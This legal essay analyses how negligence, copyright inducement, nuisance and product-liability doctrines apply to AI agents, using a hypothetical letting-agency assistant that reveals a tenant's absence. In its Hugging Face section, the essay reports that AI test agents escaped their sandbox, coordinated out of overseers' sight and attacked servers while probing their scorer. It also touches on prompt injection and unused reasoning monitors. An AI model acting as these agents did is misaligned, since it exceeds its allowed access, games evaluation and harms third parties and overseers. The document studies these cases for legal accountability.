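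The statute refers to a component, so a seller cannot defend a specially made part by pointing to lawful goods elsewhere in its catalogue. In *Ricoh v. Quanta* (2008), the Federal Circuit likewise held that a seller does not escape liability merely by embedding such a component in a larger product with other, separable features.

Copyright law has a similar test for services tailored to infringement, and Crouch (2026) observes in *Knowledge Isn't Enough* that the Supreme Court has long tried to keep the two fields parallel. But the Court did not need to consider the parts of Sony's video recorder or Cox's internet service separately. An agent platform may contain hundreds of functions, and the result of the test may depend on whether the court examines one function, the whole product or a particular combination.

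That choice was central to *Nazemian v. NVIDIA*. Three authors sued NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and also trains AI models, alleging that it trained models on pirated books. They also complained about the NeMo Megatron Framework, a toolkit for building language models that NVIDIA gave its customers. The toolkit allegedly included scripts (small programs) that downloaded and prepared The Pile, a collection of training text that included about 196,640 books.

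In a brief filed nine days after *Cox*, NVIDIA (2026) argued that the court should judge the toolkit as a whole. It said customers could use the toolkit to train models on licensed text, recognise speech or analyse biological molecules. The script worked with any dataset, and users had to modify it to turn on downloading. NVIDIA added that the plaintiffs had identified no customer who had used it to download The Pile, and warned that their theory could make the supplier of any cloud platform or compiler liable for its users' conduct.

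On 5 May 2026 Judge Jon Tigar, of the federal district court in northern California, refused to dismiss the contributory claim. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Nazemian v. NVIDIA Corporation* (2026), he agreed with the authors that the scripts were the right thing to examine. He also accepted that writing and distributing code to download and extract copyrighted files could be inducement, because advertising is only one example of encouragement. He dismissed the vicarious claim but allowed the authors to amend it. NVIDIA controlled its own tools, but the authors had not shown that it could stop customers from obtaining or using the books, or that access to The Pile attracted customers.

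TorrentFreak's *NVIDIA's Shadow Library Scripts 'Have No Other Purpose' Than Infringement, Judge Rules* (2026) makes the decision sound more final than it was. In the passage it quotes, Tigar wrote that the scripts "are alleged to have no other purpose". He was ruling on a motion to dismiss, and Frankfurt Kurnit notes that the authors must still prove that NVIDIA designed the scripts with infringement in mind. If the scripts work with any dataset, the authors could lose even if the court keeps examining the scripts alone. They will also need to show that a customer infringed. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the parties until 12 February 2027 to gather facts. The blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World reports that Tigar has since let the authors amend their complaint again to add claims that NVIDIA distributed books.

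A month after Tigar's ruling, the Supreme Court decided *Hikma v. Amarin*, a patent case about whether a generic drug maker had induced doctors to prescribe its product for a patented use. Lerner David's *Supreme Court Clarifies Induced Infringement Standard and Reinforces Skinny-Label Protection* (2026) explains that inducement requires "affirmative statements or actions", so omissions and inaction are not enough. Bloomberg Law's *High Court's 'Skinny Label' Ruling Boosts Patent Case Defenses* (2026) suggests that technology companies could use the decision too. It probably would not help a company in NVIDIA's position much, because distributing a script is an action, but it would be more useful to a platform that had only failed to block a risky combination.

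*Ricoh* suggests a reasonable middle course between judging the whole product and judging its smallest part: courts can examine any feature that customers can use separately from the rest. If courts always judged the whole product, a company could protect a piracy script by putting it in a large enough toolkit. Judging the smallest part would leave hardly any product safe, since the web address of a pirated collection has no use except to find that collection.

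### One tool, a preset or an improvised combination

If a court applied the lawful-use test to the burglary, each of the letting agency's three tools would easily pass, and so would the assistant as a whole.

A preset combination could be harder to defend. The agent developer might, for example, sell a ready-made routine called "Request quotes", which adds the tenant's address and absence dates to every message it sends to contractors. The routine as a whole has an obvious lawful use. A judge who followed *Nazemian* might look only at the function that adds the dates, but even that has a lawful use, because a contractor who has won the job may need to know when the home will be empty. The design is poor, because contractors who have only been asked for a price do not need the dates, but it is not useful only to burglars. A routine that sent a weekly list of empty homes to any outside address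 would be much closer to being useful only to burglars, although the developer would probably argue that cleaners and security patrols could use the list.

It also matters who put the combination together. If the developer designed the routine, it existed before any customer used it, and a court can examine it much as Tigar examined the scripts. The developer also chose to include the dates and could have tested the routine.

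If the agency chose the three tools from a catalogue and connected them itself, it looks more like Qwest's customers, who completed the system, while the developer supplied ordinary parts. The developer's position would be weaker if the assistant would not work until the customer had connected a calendar and an address lookup in a prescribed way, because Limelight became responsible for its customers' tagging through a similar requirement. If the court treated the assistant as a system, the developer could respond by relying on *CloudofChange*, since requiring particular components does not amount to controlling how the customer uses the whole system.

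In version B as first described, the agent picked the combination while it was running. Nobody had offered that combination as a product, so a court can test only the general assistant for lawful uses, and it passes. The developer is more exposed to liability if the court looks at who performed the steps, as in *Akamai*, because the developer's software chose the tools and, if it runs on the developer's servers, made each call from there. If the developer notices that a sequence works well and publishes it as a preset template for other customers, it has adopted the agent's choice as its own.

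### How far the rules reach beyond patents and copyright

Courts have not adopted these rules for ordinary injuries, so the tenant would be using them only by analogy. He is better off without them in one respect, because his right to keep his property does not depend on how many companies contributed to the loss. Patent law requires someone to be responsible for every step because a patent protects only the full set of steps.

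To support its case against Limelight, Akamai pointed out to the Supreme Court in 2014 that tort law can hold several polluters liable when each adds a negligible amount to a stream and the total does damage. The Court replied that the polluters had together invaded a legally protected interest, while Limelight and its customers had not. The tenant has lost $100,000 of property, so his case is closer to that of the polluted stream, and a company cannot defeat his claim merely by showing that it supplied one part of the combination.

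The joint enterprise rule originated in tort law, so the tenant could rely on it directly. It probably would not help him, because a tool provider may share revenue with the platform but rarely has an equal say in how the assistant works.

The lawful-use test is the least suitable of these rules for an ordinary injury claim. It protects suppliers from liability for what their customers choose to do, and in version B no customer chose the disclosure. It also does little to show whether the developer took reasonable care, since an assistant with many lawful uses can still be carelessly designed.

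## When is carelessness enough to make a company liable?

To win a negligence claim, the tenant must prove that the company owed him a duty to take reasonable care, that it breached that duty, that the breach caused his loss, and that the law compensates that kind of loss. Negligence is a form of direct liability, so he does not have to show that the company meant harm or helped another wrongdoer.

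In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis for claims against companies that develop general-purpose AI models. Earlier scholars mostly preferred other rules, such as strict liability. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence suits a technology with so many uses because the rule is general, flexible, and takes account of the benefits that a risky activity brings to others.

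### How much care is reasonable?

The best-known answer comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), in which a barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank while its attendant was ashore. Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of an accident without it (P) and the size of the resulting loss (L). Under his formula, omitting the precaution is careless if B is less than P times L.

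Suppose the agent developer sells its assistant to 5,000 letting agencies. At each agency there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that the assistant will tell a burglar about an empty home, and the average burglary causes a $100,000 loss. Across all 5,000 agencies, that is one burglary every two years on average, or an expected loss of $50,000 a year. A check that removes absence dates from messages to outsiders would cost $20,000 a year, including the cost of useful messages it wrongly holds back. If the check would prevent all these burglaries, leaving it out is careless. If it would prevent only 30 percent of them, it would save $15,000 a year, which is less than it costs, so leaving it out is not careless under the formula.

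A single agency's expected loss is only $10 a year, so nobody would expect it to build a $20,000 check. But if it can hide the absence dates from the assistant by changing a setting, it probably should.

Courts rarely do such arithmetic, and nobody has reliable figures for P. Judges usually ask jurors what a reasonably careful company would have done. The formula is still useful because, to apply it, the claimant must name a precaution and say what it would have cost. P is the probability that the company should have estimated beforehand, so an accident does not by itself prove that anyone was careless.

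A company cannot defend itself just by showing that its competitors take the same risks. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held tug owners liable for going to sea without working radios, although the industry had not generally adopted them. Common practice is evidence of what is reasonable, but a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution.

### Does a company owe a duty to strangers?

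The agent developer can owe the tenant a duty of care even though they have no contract. A company whose own conduct creates a risk of injury or property damage usually owes reasonable care to the people it could foreseeably endanger. In *Weirum v. RKO* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered a prize to the first listener to reach a disc jockey who was driving around the city. Two teenagers racing to find him forced another motorist off the road and killed him. The California Supreme Court held that the station owed that motorist a duty, although he had nothing to do with the contest.

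Courts are more reluctant to make a company protect people from a danger it did not create. They generally require a special relationship, as in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), where a therapist's patient threatened a woman and later killed her. The court held that a therapist in that position must take reasonable steps to protect the person in danger.

British Columbia's suit against OpenAI raises a similar question. The province alleges that the company failed to report violent activity on ChatGPT by a person who later carried out a mass school shooting, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). An American court hearing such a claim would have to decide whether a chatbot company's relationship with its users is close enough for a rule like *Tarasoff* to apply. The tenant in version B avoids this problem because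 the assistant itself sent his details to strangers.

### Must the company foresee the exact combination?

In *United Novelty v. Daniels* (1949), a man in Mississippi was cleaning a coin-operated machine with petrol in a small room with an open-flame gas heater. A rat ran out of the machine, caught fire at the heater and ran back, and the petrol vapour exploded and killed him. Although nobody could have predicted the rat, his employer was liable because anyone could have predicted that petrol vapour near a flame might explode.

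Courts generally follow the same approach and ask whether the defendant should have foreseen the kind of harm. This helps the tenant a great deal, because the agent developer could not have tested every sequence of tools. The tenant does not have to show that the developer should have predicted this particular sequence if the developer should have foreseen that the assistant would send private details to outsiders.

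However, the kind of harm cannot be defined too broadly. If "AI agents make mistakes" were enough, every accident would be foreseeable. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* limits liability to harms resulting from the risks that made the conduct careless. In its example, a man who hands a loaded gun to a child is liable if the child shoots someone, but not if she drops it on her toe. The tenant and the developer will therefore argue over how to describe the risk. "Telling outsiders private facts that they do not need" is narrow enough to be meaningful, and Qiao and colleagues measured exactly that.

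### When does a crime break the chain?

Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a burglar's crime does not excuse the developer if the likelihood of that crime is what made the developer's conduct careless. In an English case, *Stansbie v. Troman* (1948), a decorator went out for wallpaper and left his customer's front door unlocked, and a thief took her jewellery. The decorator had to pay because the risk of theft was what made it careless to leave the door unlocked. However, courts once treated a deliberate crime as breaking the causal chain in most cases, and some still do so readily.

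A New Hampshire case, *Remsburg v. Docusearch* (2003), is closer still. A man paid Docusearch, an internet investigation company, to find out where a young woman named Amy Boyer worked, then went there and killed her. The state's supreme court held that stalking and identity theft are foreseeable enough that an investigator must take reasonable care before giving a client someone's personal information. It did not decide whether Docusearch had been careless. The letting agency's companies could point out that they were only trying to get a boiler repaired, whereas Docusearch sold information about a named woman to a man it knew nothing about.

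### Negligent entrustment

A supplier can also be careless in its choice of customer. Under the rule on negligent entrustment, someone who supplies a thing is liable for the injuries that follow if they know, or have reason to know, that the recipient is likely to use it dangerously. The usual example is lending a car to a drunk friend. In *Delana v. CED Sales* (2016), a mother had begged a gun shop not to sell a gun to her mentally ill daughter. Two days later the shop sold the daughter a gun, and she shot her father. The Missouri Supreme Court let the negligent entrustment claim go ahead.

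Negligent entrustment is easier to prove than aiding and abetting because a supplier can be liable without wanting the harm, as long as it had reason to know of the danger. But the knowledge must concern the particular customer, so knowing that some users are dangerous is not enough. The older cases also involve physical objects, so a court would have to decide whether giving someone access to software counts as entrustment.

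A suit filed against OpenAI in April 2026 has similar facts, although it pleads ordinary negligence, design defect and failure to warn. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* reports that the plaintiff, Jane Doe, alleges ChatGPT worsened a user's delusions and helped him plan violence. Prosecutors charged him with four felonies involving bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. Doe says the danger will return when he regains access to ChatGPT. If OpenAI knew about him by then, restoring his access would look more like the gun shop's sale.

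### Lost property and lost money

In negligence cases, courts usually refuse to compensate strangers for purely economic loss, meaning lost money without injury or property damage. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), a months-long gas leak drove residents away from a Los Angeles neighbourhood, and local businesses lost customers. The California Supreme Court rejected the businesses' claims because their suppliers and employees had lost money too, and it saw no clear way to limit who could recover.

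The tenant lost physical property, so this rule should not defeat his claim. It could defeat the claim if the assistant had instead sent out his bank details and a thief had emptied his account. Agents can cause many harms of this kind because they mostly work with payments, accounts and data. Ramakrishnan proposes that courts extend the duty of care to economic and emotional injury when a model's behavior resembles a person's serious wrongdoing. The developer of a model that emptied someone's account would then be open to a claim, but courts have not generally adopted this proposal.

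### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although no person had asked them to. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, and it meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. They got around both restrictions. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

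Many of the agents had been given tasks that were unintentionally impossible. The agents had worked out how to produce the expected answers, but their reasoning assumed that the scoring program would also check how they got them. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, concluded that the attack was mainly a search for clues about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how the agents got their answers, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

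METR's investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices and relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from the report.

A negligence claim would focus on what OpenAI knew and what it could have done. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that an internal team had noticed an agent using a message board, and others reaching the internet, in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, but staff on call decided that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI also had automated monitors that read its models' written reasoning but was not running them on these tests. The company says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

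That evidence is damaging under the Hand formula, because OpenAI had already built the monitors and only needed to run them on more tests. OpenAI could respond that it has since used what it learned from the incident to improve them. Its other safeguards are harder to assess. The instructions and software that surround the public ChatGPT can reduce a model's tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100, but OpenAI was testing with fewer safeguards to find out what its models could do, so adding them would have made the test less informative.

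OpenAI conceded in its technical report, which Axios quotes, that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but said in a blog post published the same day that they "should have". The difference matters in negligence. Both accounts refer to the benefit of hindsight, which a court would try to set aside. Ramakrishnan worries that liability discourages companies from making such disclosures.

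Nobody could sue OpenAI for aiding and abetting here, because there was no user or human attacker to help, but a negligence claim does not require one. Hugging Face would have more trouble showing a loss that negligence law covers. The agents ran code on 41 of its servers and copied four private code repositories, according to Axios, but if the main cost was investigation and repair, a court might call the loss purely economic. Product liability might not help Hugging Face either, because the model mostly responsible was for internal use and OpenAI had not sold it to anyone.

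### The suits against OpenAI

Neither of the two suits over the break-in described here is an ordinary negligence claim by Hugging Face. On 29 September 2026, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco under California's computer crime statute. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) describes the court order LASST wants. LASST relies on AB 316 in its complaint to prevent OpenAI from blaming the agents' autonomy, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

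LASST can more easily show who accessed the computers than Amazon could, because OpenAI ran the agents itself, with no customer in between. But the provision LASST cites applies to someone who "knowingly" accesses a computer without permission or causes such access, and AB 316 does not prove that anyone at OpenAI knew what the agents were doing. The missed warnings would help LASST show knowledge, though they are better evidence of carelessness.

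California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November for public nuisance and unfair competition. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, which made the attack "entirely foreseeable". It also alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public about its safeguards, and that the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. The state also seeks civil penalties.

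The complaint and OpenAI's account differ on how the company found out. California says OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face. OpenAI said in August that its own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and that it connected the activity to the break-in the next day and then notified Hugging Face.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab". He added that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards, and would keep working with the attorney general. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, a shared problem is not a defence to negligence. The fact that other labs share the problem suggests that it is hard to solve, but also that the companies knew about it.

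Florida had sued earlier, on 1 June 2026, over ChatGPT's effects on its users. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) names five OpenAI companies and also names Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, personally. It alleges that they marketed ChatGPT as safe while knowing of its dangers, and that the chatbot has assisted mass shooters and encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) counts ten claims, including negligence, strict liability and public nuisance. The state seeks damages, court orders and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. Florida, like California, will have to prove its allegations.

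### Can an AI system be a public nuisance?

A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right the public shares, such as using a road or breathing clean air. Governments have long used the claim against people who block highways or pollute rivers. The claim suits governments because a court can order the defendant to end the problem, and they don't have to show how each member of the public was hurt. A private person can usually sue only for a special injury, different in kind from everyone else's, so one burgled tenant is unlikely to succeed.

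Whether a nuisance claim also covers companies that sell harmful products is disputed. Critics say that allowing this lets governments avoid the limits of product liability, such as the need to prove a defect. Supporters answer that some products harm whole communities and individual claims cannot undo that harm. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a nuisance judgment against companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes, knowing it was dangerous.

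American states and cities then brought nuisance claims over opioid painkillers, with mixed results. In 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson, partly because the company did not control its drugs after selling them. In 2022 a federal judge held the pharmacy chain Walgreens liable in San Francisco for filling suspicious prescriptions without proper checks. Ohio's supreme court ruled in 2024 that a product liability statute barred the claims behind a $650 million award against pharmacies. In 2025 a federal appeals court revived a West Virginia case against drug distributors.

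Florida's claim closely resembles these cases because OpenAI offers ChatGPT to the public, although OpenAI keeps more control over a chatbot than a drug company does over a pill. California's claim is closer to a traditional nuisance because it concerns what OpenAI did on its own systems. The objection that succeeded in Oklahoma is therefore weak here, and the state can compare the testing to a factory that lets poison escape. OpenAI could respond that breaking into one company's servers does not interfere with a right of the general public. California answers that the next escape could affect anyone who depends on an internet-connected computer.

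### Who was careless in the letting-agency case?

Version B gives the tenant his strongest negligence claim, and the agent developer is the most promising defendant. Its assistant created the danger, published research had shown that agents disclose too much, and theft is an obvious risk of telling strangers that a home is empty. The parties would mostly argue about precautions. Telling the model to share only what the task requires is a weak precaution, since most of the leakage that Qiao and colleagues measured persisted despite such instructions. The tenant would have a stronger argument if he proposed a fixed rule that blocks absence dates in messages to outside addresses, or a screen where staff approve each message. The developer might object to the approval screen on the grounds that busy staff would approve everything without reading it.

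Ramakrishnan's proposed malfunction doctrine would make this claim easier to prove, because a jury could find carelessness without further evidence when a model clearly fails to meet legitimate expectations of safe performance. But the test results could hurt the tenant under this doctrine. If models over-disclose in most such tasks, the developer can say that nobody should have expected better, even though the same results make the harm more foreseeable under the ordinary rule.

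The letting agency may also be liable, because it collected the dates and let the assistant read them when the task was only to get quotes for a boiler. Its best defence is that it reasonably relied on a specialist developer's product, but this is weaker if the developer had warned it or an earlier message had gone wrong. The model developer knows about the general problem but not about letting agencies. Reasonable care probably means training the model to disclose less and telling agent developers what its tests show. The tenant has a much stronger case if the model developer hid bad results.

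It is hard to say what the tool providers should have done differently. The messaging tool's provider did transmit the address and the absence date together, but it had no way of knowing whether the recipient was a contractor or the tenant's sister. Reading every customer's messages would be expensive and create privacy problems.

In version C, the stranger's trick doesn't break the chain of causation, because prompt injection is a known danger and building an agent with reasonable care includes guarding against it. The tenant could argue that an agent that has just read text from outsiders should not send private details without a person's approval. That is a stronger argument than pointing out that the attack succeeded, since no defence stops every attack. The model developer matters more here than in version B, because it can train a model to resist planted instructions. A tool provider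 may also be at fault if the stranger put the text in a calendar invitation and the calendar reader passed it on without marking it as coming from outside. Adding that mark might have taken little effort. The agency is less likely to be liable, unless it had switched off an approval step.

The tenant's claim against the developers and tool providers is weakest in version A because causation is hard to prove. The tenant must normally show that the burglary would not have happened without the company's carelessness, and the staff member could have read the calendar, looked up the address and phoned the burglar himself. But if the assistant logged in with wider permissions than the staff member had, and so showed him dates he could not otherwise have seen, the agent developer's careless design was a cause of the burglary. The tenant has a stronger claim against the agency if it hired the staff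 member without checking his record, gave him access to dates he did not need, or let him keep using the assistant after learning that he had stolen from tenants.

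## When does a defective combination make its assembler or a part maker liable?

Product liability lets a victim sue over a dangerous product even if the company that sold it was careful. The tenant would argue that the assistant was defective because it could tell strangers when a home was empty. That claim is difficult because the assistant combines the work of five companies, and most of the parts did what their makers intended.

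US courts usually divide product defects into manufacturing defects, design defects and failures to warn. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, such as a crack in one bottle out of a million. This category seldom applies to software, because every customer gets the same copy. The tenant would rely on the other two.

Courts use two main tests to decide whether a design is defective. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary user would expect. The risk-benefit test compares the dangers of the design with the cost and drawbacks of a safer one. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998) mostly follows the risk-benefit test and generally requires the claimant to show that a reasonable alternative design was available. California allows either test, but under its risk-benefit test the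 maker has to justify the design once the claimant shows that it caused the injury.

In version B, the alternative design would be the fixed rule that keeps the dates of a tenant's absence out of messages to outside addresses. The result of the consumer-expectations test is harder to predict, because few people have settled expectations about how an AI assistant writes emails. Still, most would be surprised to learn that a request for a boiler quote mentioned that the tenant was abroad.

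A product can also be defective because it lacks reasonable warnings about foreseeable risks. Here the letting agency would get the warning, but the person at risk is the tenant, who never sees the assistant. Under the Third Restatement, a warning does not generally excuse a danger the maker could reasonably have designed out. The tenant can sue even though he bought nothing. In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), California's supreme court extended strict liability to bystanders because they have even less chance than buyers to inspect a product for defects.

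### Is software a product?

The tenant can use these tests only if the assistant is a product. The Third Restatement defines a product as tangible personal property sold for use or consumption, and includes things like electricity when people buy and use them in a way similar to tangible property. Software does not clearly belong to either group.

In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who relied on an encyclopedia ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit held that the ideas in the book were not a product. It contrasted the book with aeronautical charts, which pilots use much like a compass, and suggested that software might also be a product if it fails to do its job. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), the Third Circuit held that a formula for predicting which defendants would reoffend was not a product, partly because it supplied information and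 guidance.

How software is delivered also matters, because strict product liability does not cover services. McCarty (2026) writes in *New legislation would apply product liability principles to AI* that software customers use over the internet has typically been less exposed to liability than products.

Some judges now ask whether particular features of an app count as products, rather than whether the whole app does. In 2023 a federal judge in California, hearing claims that social media apps had harmed children, asked whether each feature resembled a physical product. The court in *Garcia* also allowed product claims about how a chatbot app worked, but not about the ideas it expressed. The tenant would do well under this approach because his complaint is about a missing check on outgoing messages. The developer could reply that the harm came from information, as in *Winter*. But the information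 in *Winter* was false, and the mistake here was sending the contractors an accurate message.

The AI LEAD Act, a bill in the US Senate, would classify AI systems as products, according to Senator Hawley's office's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*. PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* says a developer would be liable for careless design, inadequate instructions or warnings, breach of an express warranty, or selling a defective and unreasonably dangerous product. The bill has a separate section on deployers. Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* adds that individuals and attorneys general could sue within four years, even over harm that occurred before the bill became law. According to Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, the bill would override state law only where the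 two conflict.

The bill would spare the tenant the argument over software but help him less with the combination. All four grounds concern what a developer designed, promised or sold, so a court would still have to decide which company designed the combination.

The bill does not appear to have advanced. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced it on 29 September 2025, the Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee that day, and wtfvote.us' *AI LEAD Act* lists no later action. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

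### The rule for makers of parts

Section 5 of the Third Restatement protects companies that supply sound parts for other companies' products. As the law firm Thompson Coe's *Component Suppliers* explains, the seller of a part is liable for harm caused by the finished product in two situations:

- The part was itself defective, and the defect caused the harm.
- The seller substantially participated in integrating the part into the design of the product, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

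The protection covers warnings as well as design. The supplier of a sound part ordinarily has no duty to warn about dangers of the finished product, according to *The Buck Stops Here*, a Florida Bar Journal article. Several states follow section 5, including Tennessee, whose Supreme Court adopted it in *Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation* (2001).

Fischer (2002) observes that the cases on part makers often look contradictory. For example, courts seldom hold suppliers of raw materials liable, but a supplier of coffee beans contaminated with arsenic would be liable for the poisoning. Under Section 5, that supplier would be liable because the beans were dangerous before anyone made coffee with them.

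In *Lee v. Electric Motor Division* (1985), a California worker hurt by a meat grinder sued the maker of its motor, arguing that the motor should have stopped as soon as someone switched it off. The motor maker was not liable because the motor was an ordinary one that suited many machines and the maker had no role in designing the grinder. A motor maker would need many experts to check every machine that might contain its motors, while a company that builds a meat grinder knows what it is building.

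Under the Third Restatement's comments, a part maker participates substantially if, for example, it designs a component specially for the finished product, helps change that product to fit the component, or plays a large role in choosing the component. Building a part to the buyer's specifications does not count, and giving technical advice about the part is not enough by itself.

### Answering for someone else's part

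Gill Tellez-Cordova made lamps in California, using power tools to grind and sand metal. He developed a lung disease and sued the makers of the tools. They replied that nothing was wrong with the tools and that the harmful dust came from the metal and from other companies' abrasive discs.

In *Tellez-Cordova v. Campbell-Hausfeld/Scott Fetzger Co* (2004), an appeals court let Tellez-Cordova's claims against the tool makers proceed, in an opinion by Justice Armstrong. According to the complaint, the discs were harmless until the tools spun them, and the tools could do nothing without discs of this kind. The makers would not have needed a large staff of experts, since they only had to know what happened when customers used the tools for their sole purpose. There was also no later manufacturer who knew more about the combination. The makers said in their briefs that the tools had many uses and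 worked on wood and plastic as well as metal, but the court had to accept the complaint's account at that stage and did not decide whether they were right.

Armstrong distinguished an earlier case in which a motor home with a leaking propane system exploded when its owner lit the stove. The stove's maker had no duty to warn about the leak, because the stove would have worked safely with a sound gas system and a match could have set off the same explosion. A closer case was *Huynh v. Ingersoll-Rand* (1993), in which a disc flew apart because it was not rated for the grinder's speed. The court held that the grinder's maker could be liable for this kind of foreseeable misuse if it had not warned adequately.

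California's supreme court limited this reasoning in *O'Neil v. Crane* (2012). Patrick O'Neil served on a warship in the 1960s, breathed asbestos dust and later died of cancer. His family sued companies that had supplied the ship's valves and pumps about 20 years earlier. By the time he served, the Navy had replaced the original asbestos gaskets and packing with other companies' products. Crane's lawyers at Horvitz & Levy stressed in their brief that Crane had not sold the parts that allegedly hurt him.

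The court ruled for the companies. It held that a manufacturer is not liable for harm from another's product unless its own product contributed substantially to the harm, or it "participated substantially in creating a harmful combined use". The valves and pumps did not need asbestos to work. The Navy had chosen it, and the asbestos was dangerous by itself. Crane could foresee that the Navy would go on using asbestos, but that was not enough to make it liable.

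Behrens and Horn, who argue for the manufacturers in *Liability for Asbestos-Containing Connected or Replacement Parts Made by Third-Parties*, report that most courts had taken the same side on such parts. New York's highest court went the other way in 2016, in another case against Crane. It required manufacturers to warn when their product needs another company's part to work as intended, whether because of its design, its mechanics or "economic necessity".

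In *Air and Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019), the US Supreme Court took a middle position in a 6–3 decision. The manufacturers had delivered pumps, turbines and blowers to the Navy without the asbestos they needed, and two sailors who worked with the equipment later died of cancer. Justice Brett Kavanaugh held that a manufacturer must warn users if its product requires another part, it knows or has reason to know that the combined product is likely to be dangerous in its intended uses, and it has no reason to believe that users will realise this. A product can require a part because the manufacturer tells customers to add it or because the product is useless without it.

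Kavanaugh thought the equipment makers were often better placed to warn than the asbestos suppliers, who might know only that their material could be used in many products. Justice Neil Gorsuch replied in dissent that the company that makes the dangerous part usually understands it best and can warn at the lowest cost. State courts do not have to follow the decision because it applied maritime law, which has a tradition of protecting sailors.

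In these decisions, a supplier was liable for someone else's part if its own product made that part dangerous, as in *Tellez-Cordova*, or could not work without it, as in *DeVries*. *O'Neil* and section 5 extend liability to a supplier that helped design the combination. A supplier was not liable on the ground alone that it could have foreseen customers combining its product with another.

### Who assembles an agent while it runs?

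These rules assume that somebody assembled the product before it caused harm. Srinivasan points out that an AI agent may select its components during the task, so a court would have to decide whether the developer of the coordinating agent is the "assembler" of a product whose parts it never specified. Srinivasan wants legislators to clarify how developers share liability in such cases. One of the three options in the post is a rebuttable presumption that the coordinating agent's developer bears the main responsibility.

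In the letting-agency case, a court could avoid much of the problem by treating the assistant, rather than each sequence of tools, as the finished product. By the day of the sale, the developer had decided how the assistant would choose tools and carry information between them, and had included no check on what leaves the agency. The developer did not have to predict a broken boiler, just as the makers of the grinders did not have to predict which lamp Tellez-Cordova would sand.

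The comparison with the grinders also holds for causation, because the address and the dates did little harm until the assistant combined them. The developer could object that its assistant has hundreds of safe uses, while the grinders, according to the complaint, had only one use. But having many uses protects part makers because someone further down the chain knows more about the final use. Here the developer should have that knowledge, because it sells a finished assistant to letting agencies.

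The tenant's claim is weaker if the developer sold a general agent and the letting agency connected the tools itself. In *Zambrana v. Standard Oil* (1972), Firestone had fitted a brass valve stem to an extension already on a customer's tyre, and the combination allegedly caused an accident. The court held that Firestone had not designed the combination, since the customer had chosen the stem and the hazard was obvious. The agency also chose its tools, but it could not easily have known that a request for quotes would draw on the calendar. Even if the agency were treated as the assembler, the tenant would have no strict liability claim against it, because strict product liability applies to businesses that sell or distribute products, and the agency only uses this one.

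The model developer supplies a part, so it would be liable under section 5 if the model itself was defective. As evidence of a defect, the tenant could cite the over-disclosure that Qiao and colleagues measured. The model developer would answer that a model cannot determine which facts are private in every business. A security patrol, for instance, may need to know that a home is empty. This answer is good if the model had no instructions about what to withhold, but much weaker if the agent developer instructed it never to mention absences and it mentioned them anyway, because a model that does not follow clear instructions is unreliable in any product.

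The model developer could also be liable for substantial participation if its engineers helped design the assistant. Selling access to the model and publishing a manual would probably not be enough.

### Does publishing a connector count as taking part?

A tool provider that publishes a connector for the Model Context Protocol makes its tool available to any agent that supports the protocol. The provider resembles the motor maker in *Lee*, which sold a standard part and did not know what machine the buyer was building. Answering a developer's technical questions would not change that.

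The provider takes a larger part in the integration if it builds a special connector for the letting agency's assistant, or works with the agent developer to decide when the assistant should use it. The provider also writes the description that the model reads when choosing tools, and that description can affect the design. "Returns appointments for a given week" only identifies the tool, while "Check this before every message to a contractor and include the tenant's availability" instructs the assistant to combine it with another tool. A provider that wrote the second description would have trouble arguing that it took no part in the integration.

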